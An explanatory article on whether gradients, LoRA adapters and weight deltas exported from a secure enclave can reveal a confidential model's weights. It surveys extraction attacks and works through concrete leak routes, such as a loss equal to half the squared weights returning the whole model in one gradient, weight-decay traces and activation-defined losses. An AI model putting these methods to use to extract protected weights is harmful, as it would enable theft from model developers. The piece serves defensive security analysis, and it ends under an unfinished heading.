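# Can gradients and fine-tuned adapters leak the weights of a confidential model?

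## Background: confidential weights, gradients and adapters

An AI language model consists mostly of *weights* (or parameters), which are billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and share it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access over the internet. RAND, an American research institute, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization in a 2024 report on protecting them.

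Outside researchers sometimes need to do more than query a model. They may want to train it further (*fine-tuning*) or measure which weights matter for some behaviour, then take the results away to study. Because those results are computed from the confidential weights, someone might be able to work backwards from them to the weights. How much they could recover depends on the kind and amount of results released and how much freedom the researcher had in producing them.

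### Why a developer lets outsiders in

One reason is safety testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds full activations and gradients (both explained below) and lets the evaluator choose the goal of the fine-tuning. They argue for deeper access because further training or direct changes to a model's internal state sometimes reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning misses. They also warn that an evaluator with activations and gradients is better placed to reverse engineer the model, and might recover internal parameters, the embedding layer (the matrix that turns words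 into vectors) or even the weights more broadly.

How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied what these networks could see. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditor network helped more than seeing the internals. For catching a developer who had swapped in the model's response to some other input, seeing the internals was decisive. For detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more was not. The study tested access to activations but not to gradients or fine-tuning, so the case for those rests more on the argument from hidden abilities.

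Access at any level still depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but developers have begun to promise more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the heads of leading AI companies had committed to hosting outside assessors with employee-level access. The evaluation group Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

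The other reason is that customers will pay to adapt a strong model to their own work. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells this service for Amazon's Nova models, and AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) lets customers start from early checkpoints, which are states saved partway through training. Customers do not get the resulting files. AWS's *Iterative Training* explains that because the Nova weights are proprietary, trained checkpoints go into "escrow" storage in accounts that AWS manages, where customers can run, test and retrain them. For one newer kind of training, described in AWS's *Restricted Model Packages*, customers cannot download, export or view the model data. Customers also cannot log in to the main training machine, as AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* notes.

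*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a tool and a piece of information, and says a developer can offer the tool while withholding the information needed to rebuild it. AWS applies this idea strictly, letting almost nothing out. A safety researcher who wants to examine gradients on her own computers, or give colleagues a fine-tuned adapter so they can check her findings, is asking for some of that information. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists outside access to models and the prevention of model theft as separate unsolved problems, and warns that broad access may conflict with security.

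### What an enclave does

An *enclave* is a protected computing environment that holds the secret weights and limits what leaves it. The word often refers to a hardware feature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes processors that use built-in keys to encrypt all data leaving the chip, including data sent to memory, and that isolate the protected program from everything else on the machine. Before sending anything, a remote user can also check that the enclave comes from a legitimate manufacturer and runs the expected code (*attestation*). Training a model inside an enclave is harder than running a finished one, because it requires larger changes to the infrastructure and makes faults harder to find.

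Encryption and isolation guard against someone who breaks into the server, but not against leaks through files that the operator has agreed to release. An *export* is any file or number that a researcher takes out of the enclave with the operator's approval.

### The terms, with a two-by-two example

A layer of a model multiplies a vector by a weight matrix. For example, if the matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the input vector is x = (1, 2), then Wx = (2·1 + 1·2, 1·1 + 2·2) = (4, 5). An *activation* is a vector that one layer passes to the next for a given input, like x and Wx here. Real models have nonlinear steps between these multiplications, and their matrices have thousands of rows.

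Suppose the correct output was (3, 4). A *loss function* turns the error into a single number that training tries to reduce. A common choice is half the sum of the squared errors, which here is ½(1² + 1²) = 1.

The *parameter gradient* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, so it has the same shape as W. For this loss it is the column of errors (1, 1) times the row of inputs (1, 2), which is a matrix whose two rows are both (1, 2). For example, raising the top-left weight from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss from 1 to about 1.01, so the top-left entry of the gradient is 1. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and the gradient for a single input vector has rank one.

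Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, W becomes W', with rows (1.9, 0.8) and (0.9, 1.8). The output changes to (3.5, 4.5) and the loss falls to 0.25. The difference W' − W is the *weight delta*, and both of its rows are (−0.1, −0.2).

An *adapter* holds a change of this sort without holding W. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study from an American AI company, gives the formula as

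W' = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. Their product has the shape of W but a rank of at most r, and r is what people mean by the rank of the adapter. In the example, set γ = 1 and r = 1, let B be the column (−0.1, −0.1) and let A be the row (1, 2). BA is then exactly the weight delta above.

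A researcher can export B and A by themselves, or add γBA to W and export the sum, called a *merged model*. The merged matrix differs only slightly from the secret matrix W, and anyone who also has the adapter can subtract γBA to recover W.

The last term is the *singular value decomposition*, or SVD, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. W splits into a piece of size 3, with 1.5 in every entry, and a piece of size 1, with the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The larger piece alone approximates W with an error of 0.5 in every entry. The weight delta has only one piece, so an analyst can tell from its SVD that a rank-one change produced it.

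### How large the exports are

A rank-r adapter for a d_in × d_out matrix has r(d_in + d_out) numbers, while the matrix has d_in × d_out. In the two-by-two example both have 4, so the adapter saves nothing. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 1/128 as many, and a rank-128 adapter has 1/16 as many. At rank 2,048 the adapter is as large as the matrix. The ranks used in practice are usually far lower. AWS, for example, offers ranks from 8 to 128 and suggests starting at 16.

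Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, is the example here of a whole model's size. The sizes below assume 16 bits, or two bytes, per number. The adapter parameter counts for ranks 1 and 256 come from Thinking Machines, and the rank-16 count is the rank-256 count scaled down in proportion to rank.

| Export | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One loss value | 1 | 2 bytes |
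| One activation vector (one layer, one word-piece of text) | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| Rank-1 adapter on all matrices | 3 million | 6 megabytes |
| Gradient of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 17 million | 34 megabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter on all matrices | about 44 million | 88 megabytes |
| Rank-256 adapter on all matrices | 0.70 billion | 1.4 gigabytes |
| Gradient of all weights | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes |
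| Full weight delta, merged model or fully fine-tuned checkpoint | 8 billion | 16 gigabytes |

Small items can add up to a lot of data. For example, the activations from a single layer for a million word-pieces, a modest amount of text for interpretability work, take up about 8 gigabytes, half the size of the model.

Smaller adapters are often enough for researchers. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that it was applied to all the layers. In reinforcement learning (training on a reward for good answers), it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. A limit on rank would therefore mainly hurt projects that train on a great deal of text.

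### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), the most detailed public proposal for guarding weights against a very strong attacker, relies on the size of the weights. It is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. "Security Level 5" is RAND's term for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable states. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft describes a target and not current practice.

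It centres on *Weight Enclaves*, isolated sections of a network that itself has no outside connection. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including fine-tuning and interpretability research, has to run there. Only software on an approved list may run, after it has been tested and cryptographically signed, and the accelerator chips check the signature before they execute anything. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside the enclave, so an outside researcher could submit a fixed training job but could not try out commands one by one.

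The last safeguard is a hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave. Even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the theft, the cap is meant to make the weights take too long to get out. Transfers too large for the cap must use encrypted physical media. The draft lets each organization set the limits according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

Thiergart and colleagues write that this works only if the protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that the organization needs other controls if this condition fails. They suggest ways to shrink the outputs further, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning or sending out only summary results, though text answers already meet the condition comfortably.

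Adapters and gradients fit much less well under a cap on exports. Thinking Machines estimates that today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters, and a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Suppose an operator wants the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take a thousand days, and so allows 2 gigabytes out per day. If the model's matrices are 8,192 wide, a rank-16 adapter on all of them is about 8 gigabytes, which uses up four days of the allowance. A rank-128 adapter uses up about a month. A single gradient of all the weights uses up the full thousand days, and a research project may want hundreds of gradients. The operator then has to refuse most of these exports or raise the cap until it no longer protects the model. Thiergart and colleagues run into the same difficulty with training one model across several sites, and speculate that the gradients might have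 to travel between enclaves once a day on physical media.

### Three questions and three kinds of recovery

A cap counts bytes, and bytes are a poor measure of what somebody learns about W. A gigabyte of adapter need not contain a gigabyte of information about the base model, and it may contain very little. A few kilobytes chosen with care could be worth more. Anyone deciding about a release has three separate things to find out:

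1. What does the export reveal by its nature, when an honest researcher has made it in the ordinary way? In the example above, the gradient with the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2) shows the direction of the input and of the errors, but it does not show W.
2. What can a researcher make the export reveal by using the interface cleverly? Somebody who can choose x freely and read Wx may send in (1, 0). The answer, (2, 1), is the first column of W. The format of the export is the same as before, and all that has changed is the researcher's control over the input.
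3. What can a researcher hide in the export? A file of numbers can carry data that have nothing to do with its declared purpose, and adapters tend to have room to spare. Thinking Machines estimated that one reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems had to absorb about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the same model takes up some 48 million.

The remedies differ too. Limits on what a researcher may compute help with the second problem but can do nothing for the third, since a dishonest researcher who has obtained secret data by any route can try to hide them in an innocent-looking file. Thiergart and colleagues note that even with signed code, an attacker can chain together operations that are harmless individually, and that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this.

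Leaks also differ in what the recipient gets. *Exact recovery* means getting the exact weights. A *working approximation* has different numbers but does most of what the original does. It may be a rounded or thinned-out copy of the weights, or a separate model trained to imitate the original's answers, which Goyal and colleagues note is possible through ordinary black-box access. *Fragments* are pieces or properties of the model, such as one layer, one column, or the width of its matrices, which Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator may be able to infer from the probabilities the model assigns to output words.

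For a thief who wants to use the model, a working approximation is nearly as good as the exact weights, so a proof that nobody can recover the weights exactly should reassure a developer only a little. The harm from a partial leak is harder to judge. The width of a matrix is a trade secret with some value to a competitor but no use to someone who wants to run the model, while a complete layer may matter a good deal to someone who already has the others.

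## How a gradient carries information about the weights

The gradient worked out above, with (1, 2) in both rows, reveals the directions of the input and the errors but nothing about W. The same is true of any single layer taken alone. But in a model with many layers, each layer's weights affect the gradients of its neighbours, so someone who has the gradients of two neighbouring layers can write equations in which the secret weights are the only unknowns.

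### From one input to a set of equations

A layer receives an activation a and multiplies it by W to give z = Wa. Let δ be the vector that holds, for each entry of z, the rate at which the loss changes as that entry changes. Engineers call δ the *backpropagated error*, because training software computes it from the last layer backwards. Now raise the weight in row i and column j by a tiny amount ε. Only entry i of z moves, by ε·a_j, and so the loss moves by δ_i·ε·a_j. The gradient entry for that weight is therefore δ_i·a_j, and the gradient of the whole matrix is

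G = δaᵀ

which is the column δ times the row a (an *outer product*). Every row of G is a multiple of a and every column is a multiple of δ. This is why the gradient for a single input vector has rank one.

W is missing from this formula, but both vectors in it depend on weights elsewhere. Suppose the layer passes z through a fixed nonlinear function φ, entry by entry, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix V. The gradient of W then shows what went into W, and the gradient of V shows φ(Wa), which is what came out. If φ has an inverse, the two together give

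Wa = φ⁻¹(input of V)

For a matrix with 4,096 rows, that gives 4,096 linear equations in the weights of W. The errors supply more equations, in the weights of V. Backpropagation computes δ by multiplying V's error by Vᵀ and then by the slope of φ at z, so a reader who has both errors learns the product of Vᵀ and one vector. In practice, some equations are lost because ReLU, a common choice of φ, replaces negative numbers with zero and so hides those entries.

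### A two-by-two recovery

A toy model computes y = uᵀWx, where u and x are two-entry vectors and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For simplicity, the loss is y. The gradient with respect to W is uxᵀ, which does not depend on W. The gradient with respect to u is Wx.

The input x = (1, 0) gives u a gradient of (2, 0), the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), the second column. Any two inputs will work if the researcher knows them and neither is a multiple of the other. For example, x = (1, 1) gives (3, 3) and x = (1, 2) gives (4, 6). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (1, 3), the second column, and subtracting that from (3, 3) gives (2, 0), the first column. So a project that runs ordinary text through a model, with no intention of extracting weights, can produce files from which somebody else could recover weights.

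### How much data a full recovery takes

A matrix with 4,096 columns needs 4,096 independent inputs, where the toy needed two. The gradient for each input can be reduced to one activation vector and one error vector, or 8,192 numbers. Over all the inputs that is 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the 16.8 million in the matrix. Using the errors as well as the activations helps only partly. After n inputs, someone who knows what W does to n activations and what Wᵀ does to n errors still has (4,096 − n)² numbers to find, which at 2,048 inputs is a quarter of the number in the matrix. However, one pass through the model yields equations for every layer at once, so in principle the same few thousand inputs are enough for all the matrices of that width.

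Software normally stores a gradient as a full matrix, so the file is much larger than its content requires. At 16 bits per number, 4,096 gradients take 137 gigabytes, although their content fits into 67 megabytes.

An export cannot reveal more bits than it contains, because a file of N bits can take at most 2^N forms and so lets its reader tell at most 2^N candidate models apart. The 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes up 268 million bits, and a single-input gradient in its short form takes up 131,072. Recovering an arbitrary matrix of this size exactly therefore requires at least 2,048 such gradients, half the number needed to solve the linear equations.

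An operator should not rely too heavily on the bound. It applies to everything that leaves the enclave, including what several researchers pool afterwards. It concerns an exact copy, and a working approximation takes fewer bits. It does not rule out recovery from a gradient summed over thousands of words, which has full rank and is as large as the matrix itself. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers, notes that the information in a response is an upper bound and does not settle how many responses recovery takes.

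### Attacks on small networks

The theory began with a slightly different gradient, that of a model's output with respect to its *input*. Companies were considering using these gradients to explain automated decisions, since they show which input features mattered. In the toy model, this gradient is Wᵀu, the error passed back one step further than usual.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient explanations can quickly reveal a model's weights. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the input gradient is w, so one query is enough. The paper's main theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with h hidden neurons. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and the gradient within each region is constant and equal to the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons active there. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron on or off. The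 algorithm moves along a random line, finds each point where the gradient jumps, and subtracts the gradients on the two sides, which gives one neuron's weights up to sign. It then solves another set of linear equations to determine the signs.

This takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the input width d. Milli and colleagues use the same kind of counting as above to argue that no method can do much better, because the network has dh + h parameters and each query returns only about d numbers. The theorem assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it does not cover layers wider than their input, which are standard in language models.

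Researchers have also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. A copy of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000. For two larger image models, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Because these copies imitate the originals' behaviour, they are evidence about approximating a model but little evidence about recovering its exact weights.

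An attacker without gradients can estimate them by nudging the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the nudge, a method called *finite differences*. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used this method to recover two-layer networks from outputs alone. With about 1.2 million queries, it copied a network of 100,000 parameters so closely that the copy disagreed with the original on only 2 of 10,000 test images. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated the problem like breaking a cipher. It extracted a network of the same size in under an hour, with about 3 million queries and a worst-case output error of about 0.00000003. It also recovered deeper networks, but only small ones. The largest with two hidden layers had 4,020 parameters, and the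 one with three had 1,110.

These attacks needed outputs in 64-bit precision, and network depth remained the main obstacle. Jagielski and colleagues explain that an attacker cannot directly control the inputs of a deeper layer or easily tell which layer a jump comes from, and that small errors in one layer carry into every calculation about the next. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) explained why earlier methods failed beyond the third hidden layer and reached deeper layers, but still named floating-point error as the main limit on complete attacks.

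Exported parameter gradients remove most of these difficulties. The researcher sees each layer's input and error directly, so they don't need to control them, guess the layer or divide by a tiny nudge. Estimation errors also don't build up with depth, because the equations for each matrix come from the gradients next to it. Someone with gradients could therefore probably do more than past attacks without them suggest.

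### Transformers

Today's language models are transformers, and as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published a recovery of a transformer's weights from its parameter gradients. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access might expose the weights, but their evidence is weaker than it may seem. They cite Milli's two-layer result, an attack on embedding layers, and a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and others on a private classification layer on top of a public model.

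The nearest demonstrations date from 2026, and they work without gradients, which makes them harder. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, took single feed-forward blocks out of small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Such a block computes

W_o(σ(W_g x) ∘ W_u x)

where σ is a smooth nonlinear function and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. They fed the block chosen vectors and estimated second derivatives by finite differences. Each hidden unit contributes to those derivatives a rank-one piece built from its own row of W_g, which gives away the row's direction. Comparing the outputs for x and −x then separates the remaining weights.

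In 64-bit arithmetic, the recovered Qwen blocks reproduced the original outputs with median errors below 0.001%. When the Qwen block ran in the 16-bit format that real systems use, the median error rose to 4.6% and only about 2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. The attack took between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries, which Shi and Fu estimate would take 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per call. They stress that they cannot yet work out a block's inputs and outputs from the outputs of a complete model. An interpretability researcher in an enclave might not need to, since feeding vectors into one layer and reading its outputs is a common experiment.

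*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, applies a related method to small vision transformers. With 8,193 queries, the attack recovered the directions of a block's first-layer weights with an average alignment of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function, where 1 is perfect. Hasan and Vassilev then used 12,000 more queries to fit the remaining weights. With the rebuilt block in place, the classifier gave the same answer as the original on 93% to 95% of images. By dimension counting, an attacker needs at least 5 matrices of second derivatives, and with 4, no direction reached an alignment of 0.90. In practice, 5 was not enough for reliable recovery, which was still patchy with 8 matrices and became reliable at 16.

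*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that on the order of d² queries recover a single attention head of width d. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between words. An input of two vectors reduces the attention calculation to a sigmoid, which has a simple inverse, so each answer becomes a linear equation in the weights. Real models run many heads in parallel, and different sets of heads can compute the same function. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) therefore merges heads that no observer could tell apart and recovers the rest, though not their original order, with exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads. For 32 heads of width 4,096, that is 2.1 billion queries, about four for each unknown weight. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Kim and Kim show that when heads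 are nearly alike, small output errors can cause arbitrarily large errors in the weights.

Published attacks on complete commercial models have recovered much less. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and others recovered the final matrix of production language models from API outputs, up to a change of basis. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. That is a fair judgement about attackers who see only outputs, but it applies poorly to an enclave, where a few thousand single-input gradients would in theory contain enough equations to determine the weights. The lack of a demonstration may be due more to limited access than to difficulty, because few people outside the companies have ever had a model's gradients without also having its weights.

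### The same equations in federated learning

Most of the large literature on gradient leaks concerns private training data rather than the weights. In *federated learning*, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Every party has the weights, computes a gradient on its own data, and sends only that gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) showed that these gradients can reveal the data. The attacker starts with random dummy data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until its gradient matches the real one. The adjusted data then come close to the private originals.

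The algebra is the same as above with a different unknown. *R-CONV* (2024) recovers a layer's input, a, from the gradients of its weights and biases. A bias is a constant added to each entry of z, and its gradient is δ itself, so dividing a row of G by the matching entry of δ gives a. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) then uses the known W to find the error one layer down, by multiplying the bias gradient by Wᵀ. A researcher in an enclave has the data but not W, and could solve the same equation for W.

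Commercial fine-tuning is a closer match for the problem of protecting a confidential model than the usual federated training, where every party already has the parameters. In the commercial setting considered in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), the provider must not see the client's data and the client must not get the provider's model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes parameter extraction as most powerful in collaborative training, where parties share gradients openly.

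This difference matters if an operator borrows defences from federated learning. Those defences protect data used to compute one gradient or a few, whereas the weights are used to compute every gradient that leaves the enclave.

### What averaging, clipping and noise change

In ordinary work, nobody exports the gradient of a single word. A training gradient is a sum over all the tokens (word-pieces) in a batch, G = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + …, and many different sets of vectors add up to the same matrix. If the batch has fewer tokens than the width of the matrix, someone with the gradient can still find the space that the activations span, but not the individual activations. *TIGER* (2026), an attack that reconstructs private text, exploits this low-rank structure, and it notes that an earlier exact attack on transformers worked only on batches of one example. Once a batch has more than 4,096 sufficiently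 different tokens, a gradient of width 4,096 has full rank, and even the span reveals nothing.

A minimum batch size is therefore a sensible rule. It has little effect on anyone who only wants average gradients, but it hinders researchers who want to trace a behaviour to particular examples. The operator should check the rank of the export as well as its token count, since repeated text adds tokens without adding rank. The operator should also control which examples go into which batch. If two batches differ by one example, subtracting one summed gradient from the other gives that example's gradient, with some rounding error.

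Some information survives averaging of any size. In the blocks that Shi and Fu attacked, doubling a hidden unit's row of W_u and halving its column of W_o leaves the output unchanged. The loss is therefore flat along that change, which gives an exact equation:

row · (gradient of the row) = column · (gradient of the column)

This relation is linear in the secret weights and holds for a sum over a million tokens as well as for one. If the block's input and output are 4,096 wide, the row and column hold 8,192 unknowns, so in exact arithmetic about 8,200 sufficiently varied batch gradients would determine them up to a common factor. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that means exporting about 550 gigabytes to learn 67 megabytes of weights. A better method might need much less, but by this estimate averaging multiplies the data an attacker must export by thousands, so a cap on exports can help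 prevent the theft.

*Clipping* shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length by multiplying the whole matrix by one number, so the directions of δ and a don't change. In the toy model, suppose the reader learns only the directions of the gradients of u: (1, 0) for the input (1, 0), (1, 3) for (0, 1), and (1, 1) for (1, 1). The first two make the columns of W equal to p(1, 0) and q(1, 3) for some unknown p and q. The third is the direction of their sum, (p + q, 3q), so p + q = 3q. This gives p = 2q, and W is q times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). With one extra input, the reader can recover W without the lengths, except for the factor q. Likewise, 4,097 inputs determine a matrix with 4,096 columns up to one unknown factor if there are no nonlinear steps.

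Two other uncertainties about the weights don't protect the model. Jagielski and colleagues point out that outputs alone never reveal the order of the neurons inside a layer or, in a ReLU network, how each neuron's strength divides between its incoming and outgoing weights. Parameter gradients reveal both, because the file lists them in the order of the weights and rescaling a neuron changes its gradients. An operator could shuffle and rescale the neurons before export, but a thief would then recover a shuffled and rescaled model that behaves exactly like the original.

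Noise is the strongest of these measures, but its usual privacy guarantee does not cover weights. DP-SGD, the standard method in private training, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, which limits what anyone can infer about one example. *TIGER* reports that attacks on the low-rank structure can be brittle under such noise or under reduced precision. But the weights stay fixed while the noise changes, so a researcher can collect more equations than unknowns and let the errors cancel. Averaging N independent measurements shrinks the noise by a factor of √N.

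Milli and colleagues found practically no difference when they replaced raw input gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the input. Hasan and Vassilev cut recovery sharply by rounding outputs or adding noise, but only while the attack's settings stayed fixed. When they adapted the finite-difference step size, average alignment rose back to 0.92 under rounding and 0.91 under noise.

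Noise and rounding cause the largest errors in the recovered weights in directions where the activations hardly vary, because the equations barely constrain the weights there. Those errors matter little to a thief who wants a usable model, since ordinary text hardly uses those directions either. Noise reliably increases the number of gradients the thief needs, with ten times as much noise requiring about a hundred times as many for the same accuracy. It therefore protects the weights only if the operator also limits the number of exported gradients and does not add fresh noise when a request is repeated.

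## What happens when the researcher chooses the loss function

So far the loss has measured how badly a model predicted some text. The deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe also lets an evaluator choose the goal of the training, which in practice means writing the loss. Suppose the operator puts no limit on what the loss can refer to, and the researcher submits

L = ½‖θ‖²

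where θ is the list of all the weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The derivative of ½θ_i² is θ_i, so the gradient of this loss is θ itself, and one call returns the whole model. For the matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the loss is ½(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 5 and the gradient has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

The researcher needs no data and solves no equations. The gradient file has the same format and size as any other gradient of all the weights, so a reviewer who checks only those would find nothing odd. An ordinary loss can also include a ‖θ‖² term, since adding a small multiple of it is an old and common way to keep a model from memorizing its training data.

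### Weight decay

Most training software achieves much the same thing with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. An honest researcher may leave it on without a thought. With a step size η and a decay rate λ, one step of full fine-tuning is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η · (update from the data)

After T steps with weight decay, the weight delta contains roughly −ηλT·W, plus whatever the model learned. In the earlier example, the training step without decay gave a delta whose rows were both (−0.1, −0.2). Adding decay with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 changes the rows to (−0.12, −0.21) and (−0.11, −0.22). The difference between them, (−0.01, 0.01), comes entirely from W and is −0.01 times the difference between W's rows.

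Weight decay leaves only a faint trace in an ordinary run. Fireworks AI, which hosts training for other people's models, gives a sample training call with a step size of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01. A thousand such steps shrink each weight by 0.01%, so a weight of 0.02 moves by 0.000002. Adam, the optimizer usually used to turn gradients into weight changes, can move a weight five times that far in a single step, so the learned changes obscure the decay. Rounding the original and trained weights to 16 bits before subtracting them would erase the trace, because the common 16-bit format has gaps of about 0.0001 between values near 0.02.

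If the researcher also controls the loss, the trace that weight decay leaves in the delta is no longer faint. A constant loss has zero gradient, so only weight decay changes the weights, and the delta is an exact multiple of W. The multiple may be tiny, but anyone can scale it up. An operator who releases full weight deltas should therefore turn weight decay off, or at least not let the researcher set it.

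Weight decay on an adapter does not leak W in this way. It shrinks only B and A, whose usual starting values (zeros for B, random numbers for A) do not come from W. The decay does not apply to W, which stays frozen, so the result is just a smaller BA.

Two choices can leak information about W. One is applying the penalty to the sum W + γBA, which adds the term γλWAᵀ to the gradient of B. This term is W multiplied by vectors that the researcher knows. The other is computing the starting adapter from the secret weights. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such method, PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the largest SVD components of W.

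### What the loss can depend on

An operator can prevent the ½‖θ‖² trick by not letting the loss take the weights as input. For interpretability research, the natural choice is to still allow internal activations. The nnsight library, for example, lets a researcher submit simple operations on activations, which run on the remote server that holds the model. But a loss defined on activations is nearly as unsafe as one defined on weights.

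A researcher who chooses the loss can read a row of a weight matrix directly from a gradient. Suppose a model multiplies its input by U and then by W, with no nonlinear step in between, and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Suppose also that the researcher sets the loss to the first entry of W's output. That entry is the first row of W times the vector that enters W, so the error passed back to U is that row, (2, 1). If U's input is (1, 0), the gradient with respect to U has (2, 1) as its first column and zeros elsewhere. The previous section needed systems of equations because the text determined the errors, whereas here the researcher sets them through the loss.

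Averaging over a batch does not prevent the leak. Suppose we add a second input, (0, 1), and let its loss be the second entry of W's output. The summed gradient of U now has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 3), which are the two rows of W. In the same way, the gradient from one batch of 4,096 suitable tokens could reveal a whole matrix with 4,096 rows. Nonlinear steps multiply each entry by a slope, but a researcher who has the activations can calculate the slopes. A minimum batch size is therefore a sensible rule for ordinary training gradients but does little against a loss defined on activations.

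In the strictest design, the loss can depend only on *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to particular tokens.

### Tinker's custom-loss call

Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind called Tinker. Customers write their own training program and run it on an ordinary computer, and the company's servers do the heavy computation. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four functions that connect the two, for generating text, computing gradients, updating the weights and saving the training state. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains what happens when a customer wants a loss that is not on the built-in list:

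1. The server runs the model on the customer's text and sends back the log-probability of each target token.
2. The customer's computer evaluates the loss and works out how fast it changes with each log-probability. This gives one number, c_t, for each target token t.
3. The customer's computer sends these numbers to the server, which computes the gradient of the weighted sum c₁ log p₁ + c₂ log p₂ + … and adds it to the adapter's gradient.

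The weighted sum has exactly the same gradient as the customer's loss, however complicated that loss is. One documented example trains a model on a multiple-choice question by comparing only the four answer letters. The extra pass through the model increases computation by 50%, and a call can take up to three times as long.

The server never receives the customer's loss function, only a list of numbers c_t. From these it computes the gradient G = c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + …, where G_t is the gradient of one log-probability. The customer cannot use ½‖θ‖² as the loss because θ is not an input to the function. This is a much better safeguard than scanning submitted code for suspicious terms, and it doesn't require anyone to review the code.

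Tinker does not protect any secrets, though. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, it fine-tunes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and customers can download their trained weights too. The company's own model, Inkling, is also open, as Thinking Machines announced in July in *Inkling* (2026). The closest to an exception is its successor, Inkling 2 Small. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported on 6 November, in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), that developers could train it through Tinker and that its weights would be released a week later. So there is a working design for an output-only loss, but no public record of how well it protects confidential weights.

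### What an output-only loss still exposes

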